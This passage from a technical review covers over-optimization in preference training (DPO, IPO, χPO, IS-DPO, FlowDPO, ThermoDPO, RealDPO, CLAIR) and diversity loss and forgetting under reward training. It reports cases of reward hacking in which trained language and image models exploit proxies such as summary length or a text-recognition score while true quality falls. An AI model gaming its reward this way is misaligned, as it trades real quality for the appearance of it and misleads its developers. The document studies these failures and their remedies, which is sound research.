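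Correcting the reward with reference images didn't remove all of its biases. Compared with the original model, the PickScore version still lost some image quality, and the text version lost some aesthetic appeal. The policy's pictures also scored higher than the references throughout training. By Mao and colleagues' criterion, that may indicate hacking, although it could also mean that PickScore still scored the references too low.

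A discriminator can also reward differences unrelated to quality. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction pictures as references, the policy adopted those styles. This is useful for changing a generator's style, but a poorly chosen set of photographs could train the policy to copy irrelevant features. If every photograph had a watermark, for example, the policy could earn a higher reward by drawing watermarks.

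## Preference training on fixed datasets

Direct preference optimization (DPO) normally uses a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred output and a rejected one, so the policy can't be rewarded for an exploit it discovers during training. Even so, the policy's outputs often improve for a while and then get worse, much as in reinforcement learning.

### How DPO turns a reward into a loss on pairs

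DPO starts from the best possible policy under a reverse-KL penalty, π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, puts the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l at σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Both outputs answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. Putting the trained policy π in place of π\* gives a loss that contains no reward model:

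L = −average of log σ(βm), with m = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

The margin m measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred output. The quantity β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] acts as an *implicit reward*, so the policy also serves as its own reward model.

Two related methods apply different losses to the same margin. Identity preference optimization (IPO) minimizes (βm − 1)², and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) minimizes max(0, 1 − βm). With β = 0.1, IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 10, and SLiC's is zero at any margin of 10 or more. DPO's loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. At the same β, it is 0.31 at a margin of 10 and 0.007 at 50. If the data always favor one output of a pair, DPO keeps widening the margin between the two at any value of β, so the KL penalty in its derivation may constrain the policy only weakly.

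### Probability can move to outputs in neither column

The loss depends only on the odds between the two outputs in each pair. In this example, a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset compares two of them:

| Output | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 40% | 79% | 7.9% |
| Rejected answer | 40% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Answer in neither column | 20% | 20% | 92% |

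Both policies favor the preferred answer over the rejected one by 79 to 1, so they have the same DPO loss. But policy B has moved almost all of its probability to a third answer that nobody judged. An explicit reverse-KL penalty would distinguish the two policies, since the divergence from the reference model is 0.50 for policy A and 1.27 for policy B. Comparisons that included the third answer would also distinguish them, but a text prompt has far too many possible answers for a dataset to cover.

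Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, prove that under certain conditions, such as conflicting preferences, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while giving probability to outputs outside the data. They also trained a small network, which chose among three actions at each step, on a few example sequences and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, though the DPO results varied a lot between runs.

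The preferred output's probability can fall even when training is working. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs first, so the average of log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] approximates the negative of the forward KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. KL divergence is positive whenever the two models differ, so this average has to fall below zero as the policy changes. In experiments on summarization, quality rose at first as the average fell, and declined only later.

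### Over-optimization without a reward model

For those experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran each of the three losses at seven values of β. For 256 new posts, GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When β was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Each run went through the data only once, so the decline can't come from repeating the same pairs. The same pattern appeared with Gemma 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data.

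The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization under IPO. Gao and colleagues, who used a separate reward model, had found that larger and smaller policies over-optimized by about the same amount. The results may differ because a larger policy in DPO also has a better implicit reward. Gao and colleagues' formula, d(a − b log d), also fitted the DPO win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence that performance declines for the same reason in both settings.

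Length was one feature the models exploited. The smaller the model, the more closely its implicit reward tracked the length of its summaries. A length penalty changed the results but didn't stop the over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends partly on the definition, because DPO has no separate proxy reward to compare with quality. The closest equivalents are the training loss and the policy's accuracy at picking the preferred output of a pair. Among models of the same size, neither predicted the win rate well, so a developer who watched only those two measures could easily miss the decline.

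### The same loss with fresh samples or a fixed dataset

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares fixed data with rollouts, which the Pythia experiments don't do. It uses the IPO loss and changes only where the preference pairs come from. Its four datasets cover summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

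Like Gao and colleagues, Tang and colleagues used a large model in place of human judges. This "golden" preference model had 11 billion parameters and relabeled every pair. The offline policy learned directly from these pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller proxy preference model on the same pairs, then used it to judge new pairs the policy generated during training. Both policies had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, using the golden model to judge their responses to 2,048 prompts.

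Both online and offline training over-optimized, but the online policy generally did better at the same KL divergence. Its best result was also higher on all four tasks, most clearly on summarization and helpfulness. Offline training had the advantage of more tuning, since the researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for it but used one fixed setting online.

They then tested several explanations for the gap:

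- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. This helped little, except on the chat task. The same pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did, so the pairs seem to help most when they resemble what the policy currently produces.
- **Quality.** They built a dataset from the outputs of the finished online policy, which were much better than the originals. An offline policy trained on these pairs ended up only slightly better than the starting policy.
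- **Closeness to the starting policy.** Pairs with one output from the starting policy and one from an early online checkpoint worked better than pairs from an early and a late checkpoint. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the starting policy had been fine-tuned on its outputs.
- **Accuracy at judging pairs.** Offline policies picked the preferred output in 60% to 70% of the original pairs. Online policies did no better than chance, yet wrote better answers.
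- **Size.** With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed slowly but remained.

The result depends partly on the loss. When the model trained only on the better output of each pair, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. On the chat task, the original offline data did too.

This is the strongest evidence against the simple hypothesis that avoiding rollouts reduces hacking. The online policy could exploit its proxy, which became less accurate as the policy's outputs drifted away from the data. It still gained more true quality per unit of divergence than a policy trained without a reward model. Better information can't explain the gap, because both policies learned from the same preferences. The earlier summarization results from Chang and colleagues fit this pattern, since DPO moved more than twice as far from the reference model as PPO and won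 fewer comparisons.

The experiment has limits. A golden model can share blind spots with a proxy trained on its labels, so an exploit that both score highly would go undetected. Matching on KL divergence also differs from matching on proxy reward. Most of the responses in these datasets came from language models, so the experiment compares fixed data with fresh data, not human text with generated text. Still, the quality test suggests that excellent human-written examples may teach a policy little through this kind of loss if they are unlike anything it would write.

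### When fixed data protects against a wrong reward

Some evidence from simulated robotics points the other way. In 2023, Li, Misra and colleagues trained robot policies on fixed recordings after replacing the true rewards with zeros or their negatives. On many standard datasets, the policies still performed well, an effect they called a "survival instinct" in offline reinforcement learning. An online learner trained on negated rewards would normally learn to do the task badly.

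Part of the explanation is that many offline algorithms are *pessimistic*, meaning they assume a poor outcome for any action the data don't cover. Suppose an algorithm assigns −100 to any plan that leaves the data, while a wrong reward gives plans within the data scores between −10 and 10. The algorithm will then choose a plan within the data, whatever the wrong reward favors.

Second, the data are often narrow in a helpful way. A recording of a hopping robot may end when the robot falls, so the long recordings all show it upright. A policy that stays within such data for a long time has to keep hopping. If the recordings also showed the robot lying on the floor in many positions, pessimism would do much less to keep it upright.

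This protection has a drawback, since a policy that performs well under a negated reward has learned little from the reward. These recordings came from simulations, so the protection doesn't depend on the data being real.

DPO lacks both parts. Its loss doesn't assign low value to outputs outside the data, so it doesn't penalize policy B in the earlier example. Preference datasets also contain both good and bad answers, so staying close to all of them wouldn't guarantee quality.

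### Adding pessimism to DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues introduced chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) in 2024 to supply the missing pessimism with a small change to the loss. χPO replaces DPO's log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y), with z + log z. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy makes a rare output common.

In the earlier three-picture example with a one-in-a-thousand exploit and β = 1, the combined penalty cuts the exploit's share at the optimum from 64% to 0.7%. The average true reward rises from 0.40 to 0.52 instead of falling. Even with β = 0.1, the exploit's share is only about 7%.

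The extra term also separates the two policies that have the same DPO loss. With β = 1, policy A's margin rises from 4.4 to 6.3 and policy B's only to 4.6, so policy A has the lower loss. The new loss rewards keeping the preferred answer probable as well as keeping the odds between the two answers right. Some ties remain, because if a dataset contains equal numbers of judgments in each direction for two equally likely answers, a policy can still stop producing both without raising its loss.

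Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose outputs the data cover well, without requiring good coverage of every policy that training might reach. The guarantee is of little use if the data cover only poor policies well.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to make fixed pairs behave more like fresh ones. They show that the DPO loss contains a term that acts like a reverse-KL penalty if the pairs come from the current policy. With fixed pairs, the resemblance holds only while the policy is near its starting point. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

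w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

and caps w so that a few pairs can't dominate. Training already computes these probabilities, so the method needs no new samples. If both outputs in a pair have become a tenth as likely as they were, the pair's weight falls to 0.01. DPO would keep pushing both down, while IS-DPO almost stops learning from the pair. The weights can't correct an output that the dataset lacks, but they slow the process that sends probability there.

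Nguyen and colleagues tested this on summarization with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, much as Pythia had. IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level over two passes through the data, at a much lower KL divergence. χPO also avoided the worst of the decline.

They also trained on dialogue and general instructions, with β = 0.05. The first two result columns show win rates against the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench test how well a model follows instructions.

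| Training | Win rate, reward model as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with fine-tuning on preferred answers | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO on every measure, by about 3 percentage points on the dialogue data. χPO did best on AlpacaEval but worse than DPO on the other three measures. The length penalty raised the win rate under one of the two judges and cut it by 13 points under the other, so a 3-point gain under either judge is modest evidence. The comparison also has no online run, so it doesn't show how much the weights would narrow the gap that Tang and colleagues found.

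### Manifold drift in image generators

Flow models need a different version of DPO because computing the exact probability of a picture is too expensive during training. FlowDPO uses prediction errors instead. It adds noise to both pictures in a pair, measures the model's squared error on each, and subtracts the reference model's error. Writing Δ_w and Δ_l for the results, the loss is

L = −average of log σ(−β(Δ_w − Δ_l))

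The model can lower this loss by predicting the preferred picture better or the rejected one worse. Suppose the reference model's error is 1.0 on both. A model with an error of 0.9 on the preferred picture and 1.0 on the rejected one gets Δ_w − Δ_l = −0.1. A model with errors of 1.5 and 3.0 gets −1.5, and so a lower loss, although it predicts both pictures worse than the reference model does.

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting damage geometrically. Natural pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers often imagine that part as a thin curved surface, or *manifold*. *Manifold drift* occurs when training makes a generator produce pictures off the surface that the pretrained model covered.

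Under their theorem, a generated picture leaves the surface if a single training step moves it even slightly perpendicular to the surface, provided the step is small enough. This holds for any loss, including ordinary fine-tuning, and the departure can be too small to see. The theorem shows how drift can happen, but not that FlowDPO always causes it or that drift explains reward hacking in general. Han and colleagues also accept that leaving the surface may improve a weak generator.

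Their remedy, ThermoDPO, adds the error on the preferred picture to the loss. The version in their experiments minimizes the average of

τ log(1 + exp[(Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ] + exp[(1 − t)² ℓ_w/τ])

where ℓ_w is the squared error on the preferred picture, t is the noise level and τ is a temperature that changes with it. At low temperatures, the expression is close to the largest of zero, Δ_w − Δ_l and the weighted error ℓ_w. Ruining predictions for the rejected picture then stops helping, because the error on the preferred one still counts. This anchor resembles the data term in DDRL, but it uses the preferred half of each pair.

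Han and colleagues first tested it on points in three dimensions. The true data lay on a curved surface with two preferred bumps and a non-preferred dip. They trained all methods for 10,000 steps. The score averages the share of generated points that lay on the surface and the share that also lay in a preferred region.

| Training | In a preferred region | On the surface | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
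| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% | 0.629 |
| χPO, β = 100 | 43.0% | 88.4% | 37.2% | 0.628 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred points only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% | 0.858 |
| FlowDPO with that fine-tuning, β = 1 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% | 0.857 |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% | 0.899 |

With β = 1, FlowDPO moved nearly every point toward the preferred regions, but none landed on the surface. With a larger β, the points stayed on the surface, but the model learned little. χPO had the same problem, perhaps because it was designed for probabilities rather than prediction errors.

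Fine-tuning on the preferred points alone did almost as well as ThermoDPO. With ten times as many steps, fine-tuning reached 0.954. Han and colleagues report no ThermoDPO result for that many steps, so the toy experiment is better evidence for anchoring on good data than for this particular loss.

They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render legible text. For each of 1,000 prompts, the original model generated 64 pictures, and they paired the best and worst based only on a text-recognition program's score. The results are for a guidance strength of 4.5, which controls how closely the model follows the prompt.

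| Training | Text score | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred pictures | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with that fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 |
| FlowDPO with a KL-style penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO raised the text score and lowered the other three. This is reward hacking by the usual definition, even though the policy trained on a fixed dataset and never interacted with a reward model. The damage was less clear at a guidance strength of 2.0, where the text score rose from 0.36 to 0.93 and HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18, but GenEval fell from 0.53 to 0.49.

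ThermoDPO and FlowDPO with fine-tuning can be compared at nearly equal proxy reward, with text scores of 0.87 and 0.88. ThermoDPO's HPSv3 score was 0.61 higher. But the chosen checkpoints had used very different amounts of compute, and the human check covered only 30 prompts, all judged by one of the paper's authors. On a second generator, FLUX.2-klein, ThermoDPO again improved all four scores, while FlowDPO improved the text score more but lowered the other three.

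The model itself generated all the pictures in these pairs. The pictures were fixed in advance and close to the starting policy, but FlowDPO still exploited the text score. Adding a term that kept the preferred pictures probable prevented most of the harm without using any photographs.

### Real videos as the preferred examples

In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used real videos as the preferred examples. They collected stock videos of people eating, walking, playing sports and doing other everyday activities, then had another model write a caption for each. For every caption, the video generator CogVideoX-5B produced three videos, which became the rejected examples. They trained with a diffusion version of DPO, slowly updating the reference model toward the policy.

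The results for Pythia and FlowDPO show that a policy can over-optimize the loss even without a reward model. Removing the reward model does remove its particular biases, such as higher scores for saturated color, but that isn't enough to establish Cheng and colleagues' claim that the method avoids reward hacking.

Ten people ranked the results for 18 test cases, and the researchers converted the rankings into win rates:

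| Training | Overall quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the real videos | 58.2% | 59.1% |
| LiFT, which weights examples by a reward | 67.3% | 65.0% |
| VideoAlign, DPO with generated pairs | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| RealDPO | 73.3% | 71.0% |

Fine-tuning on the real videos alone made the model worse, so the contrast with its own videos seems to have helped. Han and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning on preferred examples worked well. Stock footage may be harder to imitate than their preferred pictures, which came from the model itself.

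The benefit is smaller in automatic scores. When the multimodal model Qwen2-VL judged motion in the 18 cases, RealDPO scored 91.7%, compared with 90.2% for the original model and 92.0% for both LiFT and VideoAlign. On a broader set of prompts, RealDPO scored 89.5%, slightly below the original model's 89.9%. RealDPO's lead over VideoAlign in the human rankings suggests that using real videos as the preferred examples may help, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

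When every preferred video is real and every rejected one is generated, the model can also lower the loss by learning any consistent difference between the two groups. It might learn camera grain, compression marks or the lighting of stock footage before it learns how people move. Once such a cue separates the pairs well, the model learns little else from them, because the size of a DPO update is proportional to σ(−βm), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 when βm reaches 5. A model that reached that point using grain alone would learn about motion from those pairs at about one seventy-fifth of the original rate.

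Some of these cues are worth learning, because a video with natural grain does look more real. Others would only make every video resemble stock footage, just as a discriminator trained on photographs with watermarks could reward watermarks. The rankings measure only the finished videos, so they can't show which differences the model learned from. A better test would give both videos in each pair the same incidental features. Cheng and colleagues mention a related method, RDPO, that makes both videos in a pair by adding controlled noise to real ones. An experimenter could also pair real videos with copies in which only the motion is wrong, then check whether the trained model improves as much.

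### Pairs that differ by a small revision

Pairs that differ only where it matters are easier to make with text. In 2024, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues introduced *contrastive learning from AI revisions* (CLAIR). The policy writes an answer, and a stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected example and the revision the preferred one. If the revision only corrects a date, the policy learns about the date and not about tone or length.

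CLAIR also keeps both the chosen and rejected responses close to the policy's own outputs, the property that helped most in the offline experiments by Tang and colleagues.

The same researchers proposed *anchored preference optimization* (APO), which controls where the probabilities go as well as the odds between them. With r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the two outputs, one version minimizes

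−σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

This raises the preferred output's probability and lowers the rejected one's. With β = 1, policy A from the three-answer example gets a loss of −0.64 and policy B gets −0.16, although DPO treats them as equal. Another version, for policies that already write better than the preferred examples, lowers the probability of both outputs but lowers the rejected one's more. To choose between the versions, a developer has to know whether the preferred examples are better than the policy's own outputs. The same question arises whenever a developer treats human text as the preferred example.

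D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 CLAIR pairs with APO. This improved its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, by 7.65% and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. CLAIR pairs worked better than the other kinds of pairs they tried. Because the answers are fixed, it is hard to raise the score through style alone, but the researchers didn't measure over-optimization directly.

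In CLAIR, models write both outputs in each preference pair. People could instead lightly correct the policy's own drafts. This would add human judgment without making every preferred example look human and every rejected one look generated. A person can correct a sentence in a minute, but has no comparably quick way to fix how a figure walks in a generated video.

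## Diversity, forgetting and the mismatch between training and use

Reward training can improve a model's typical output while reducing the variety of its outputs and making it worse at tasks the reward doesn't measure. Neither loss necessarily shows up in a proxy reward or in ratings of single outputs. Using real data can add another problem, because a model trained only on good human material may later have to continue from its own flawed work.

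### Variety for one prompt and variety across sources

Diversity can mean variety among the outputs for one prompt or across different prompts and source materials. Suppose an image-editing model receives 1,000 different photographs with the instruction "make it autumn". Its outputs will differ because the photographs do, even if it adds the same orange maple every time and always returns the same output for a given photograph.

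This kind of collapse is easy to miss because the total variance of a set of outputs is the average variance within each prompt plus the variance between the prompts' averages. If these are 2 and 8, a model that loses all its variety within prompts still has 80% of the original total, so a gallery with one picture per prompt would look about as varied as before.

Variety across sources can also shrink, as it did when chatbots' revisions of student essays moved toward one another.

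Every common measure of diversity has blind spots:

| Measure | What it calculates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | How far apart outputs are in the features of an image or text network | The number of distinct types. Two groups of 12 near-copies, one unit apart, score 0.52, and so do 24 pictures that all differ by 0.52 |
| Vendi score | The effective number of distinct outputs, from 1 if all are identical to n if n outputs have nothing in common | Whether the differences are wanted, since noise and distortion also count |
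| Recall | The share of a reference set that has a generated picture close to it | Good outputs unlike anything in the reference set |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | The difference between the feature distributions of generated and reference pictures | Whether a change comes from quality or variety, and which prompts have collapsed |
| Distinct word sequences | How often short runs of words repeat | The same idea in different words |

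Two measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model on creative questions. GRPO raised the diversity of word sequences from 0.413 to 0.497 but lowered the diversity of meaning from 0.220 to 0.193.

### How each KL direction treats a missing mode

A *mode* is a cluster of similar, likely outputs, such as pictures of dogs. Take again a distribution q that is half cats and half dogs, and let the policy draw dogs less and less often:

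| Dogs among the policy's pictures | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| None | 0.69 | Infinite |

Reverse KL barely changes once dogs are rare, because it averages over the policy's own pictures and hardly any of them show dogs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that on-policy training makes this worse. The penalty applies only to pictures the policy generates, so when the policy stops drawing dogs, nothing in the training signal makes them more likely again. With forward KL on a dataset, half the examples are still dogs, and each one trains the policy to make dogs more likely.

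Adding a reward complicates this. Suppose a cat earns 1.0 and a dog 0.9. The formulas from earlier sections then give these shares of dogs at the optimum:

| Penalty strength β | Dogs with a reverse-KL penalty | Dogs with a forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.001 | Practically 0 | 0.5% |

With a strong penalty, the two directions of KL give nearly the same result. With β at 0.001, a common setting, a cat is about 10⁴³ times as likely as a dog under reverse KL, and forward KL also leaves few dogs. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on penalty strength and on how rewards compare with reference probabilities. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also lists the type of penalty as a cause, which fits the middle row better.

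Under either penalty, two outputs with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so a correct but unusual answer stays unusual. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a language model equally for writing "1" or "2". Over a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing a single answer, usually "1", which the original model already favored. The optimum would have kept the original odds, so a complete collapse must also have a cause in the training process. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward.

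GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of rare outputs that score above a threshold, so that the optimal policy produces all such outputs equally often. In the "1" or "2" test, many runs then produced both answers about equally often. On the creative questions, the original model averaged 4.01 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 after GRPO and 4.62 after training with this method and a forward-KL penalty.

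When the reward is flawed, this correction also makes rare exploits more likely, because they score above the threshold too. In the earlier example of a dull picture, a good picture and an exploit, with β = 1 and a threshold of 1, the exploit would get the same probability as the good picture, about 39%. An ordinary reverse-KL penalty would hold a one-in-a-million exploit to 0.2%. The same term in the formula protects against rare exploits and biases the model against rare good outputs.

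### Diversity scores for image generators

Liu and colleagues measured how much variety ordinary reward training removes, and designed a method called DRIFT to preserve more of it. DRIFT changes GRPO in three ways:

- It generates twice as many pictures as it needs for each prompt and trains on a closely grouped half, which leaves out extreme rewards.
- It adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt, mostly in the early denoising steps, so that one prompt leads to more varied layouts.
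- It gives a bonus to pictures that differ from the others in their group.

These results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DreamSim measures perceptual differences between pictures.

| Training | PickScore (proxy reward) | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.647 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
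| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.444 | 43.1 | 0.14 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty preserved only a little more variety at the same proxy reward. DRIFT had the highest reward and the most variety of the trained models, but it still lost about 40% of the original Vendi score. The paper's largest reported improvement, 81% in recall, is an average over several baselines that had lost nearly all their recall. Because DRIFT's bonus uses DreamSim, the Vendi score and recall are more independent evidence of variety than DreamSim-based measures.

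Liu and colleagues define the bonus as the change in diversity from one denoising step to the next, and argue that it therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. But these changes add up to the diversity of the finished picture, so the bonus can change which pictures rank highest. If the bonus has a weight of 0.5, a picture with a reward of 0.75 and a diversity of 0.3 scores 0.90, while one with a reward of 0.80 and a diversity of 0.1 scores 0.85. A diversity reward is also a proxy that a policy can exploit. Liu and colleagues found that noisy or low-quality pictures can earn a large bonus, so they cap it.

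He et al. reported that GARDO, their method with a selective penalty, improved diversity, measured as the average distance between pictures for the same prompt. In the GenEval task, diversity fell from 21.84 to 15.6 under GRPO but rose to 24.95 under GARDO. An ordinary KL penalty kept it at 21.73, but the GenEval score was only 0.81 instead of 0.95. Without GARDO's extra weight for unusual pictures, diversity was 19.98.

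GARDO's pictures were more varied than the original model's in one study and much less varied in the other. The rewards may explain part of the difference, because many pictures can satisfy GenEval's checks equally well, whereas PickScore gives higher scores to a particular look. The way diversity was measured may also contribute, since He and colleagues apparently scored it with the same DINOv3 features that GARDO uses to identify unusual pictures.

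### Rewarding a whole set of pictures for resembling real ones

A reward that scores one picture at a time can't register that all the pictures are alike. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, therefore reward sets of pictures for matching real photographs. Their reward is the negative of FID, which is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

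where m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the generated and real pictures, and S₁ and S₂ describe how the features vary and correlate. If the model draws the same dog every time, S₁ shrinks and FID usually gets worse, even if the dog is perfect.

FID normally requires about 50,000 pictures, and one number for all of them would give little guidance on which to reinforce. The researchers solve this by replacing a few pictures at a time:

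1. Generate 5,000 pictures, balanced across the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.
2. Replace 50 of them with new pictures of the same classes.
3. Calculate the FID between the new set and 5,000 real photographs, and give its negative to all 50 new pictures as their reward.
4. Repeat with other groups of 50, and train on the quarter of the pictures with the highest rewards.
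5. Generate a new set of 5,000 every ten training steps.

SiT is a model that generates images of a given class. After 450 steps of training, its FID improved from 8.30 to 5.77 (lower is better). The same distance computed on DINOv2 features, which training did not use, also improved, from 230 to 165. Training the same model on ImageReward, which scores images one at a time, worsened FID to 34.26 and produced repetitive images with strange rainbow patterns.

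Here, real photographs define the reward, but the policy still learns entirely from rollouts. The comparison with ImageReward favors the new method because that method was trained to improve FID, but the DINOv2 result suggests that the gain doesn't come only from exploiting one network's features. Li and colleagues show varied sample pictures but don't measure variety separately, and better image quality can also lower FID. The reward is based on 5,000 pictures spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or about five per class, so it contains limited information about the variety within each class.

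Direct measurements of per-prompt variety come mainly from methods that use no real data, such as DRIFT, GARDO and the method of Passaro and colleagues. The evidence for SRPO is human ratings of realism and aesthetics, and the evidence for DDRL is mostly votes and held-out rewards. A model that drew the same excellent picture every time it was given a particular prompt could do well on these ratings, votes and rewards. Image-editing benchmarks have the same limitation, because they grade each edit separately.

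### Forgetting what the reward doesn't test

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. Two studies from 2025 found that supervised fine-tuning on outside answers caused more forgetting than training on rollouts, which suggests that outside data does not generally keep a model stable.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. GRPO rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of versions so that one poor setting would not decide the result, then compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated tests. GRPO improved on the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning improved on them but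 weakened older abilities. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

*Retaining by Doing*, the other study, reports similar results for larger models. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
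| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The outside answers came from a larger Llama model, so this experiment doesn't test human data, but it does help separate the effect of outside data from the effect of fixed data. Supervised training on correct answers that the model itself had generated before training also caused severe forgetting. When *Retaining by Doing* generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Fresh samples therefore seem to matter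 more than the penalty or which model wrote the first set of answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the result to how far training moves the policy. Many different policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one near the starting point because it reinforces answers the model already gives. They tested this with a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so there were many perfect solutions. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models.

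They then calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Outside data therefore don't worsen forgetting if they resemble what the model would produce anyway, but human writing rarely does. *Retaining by Doing*, however, found cases where KL divergence didn't predict forgetting, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that it only partly predicts it. That paper also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

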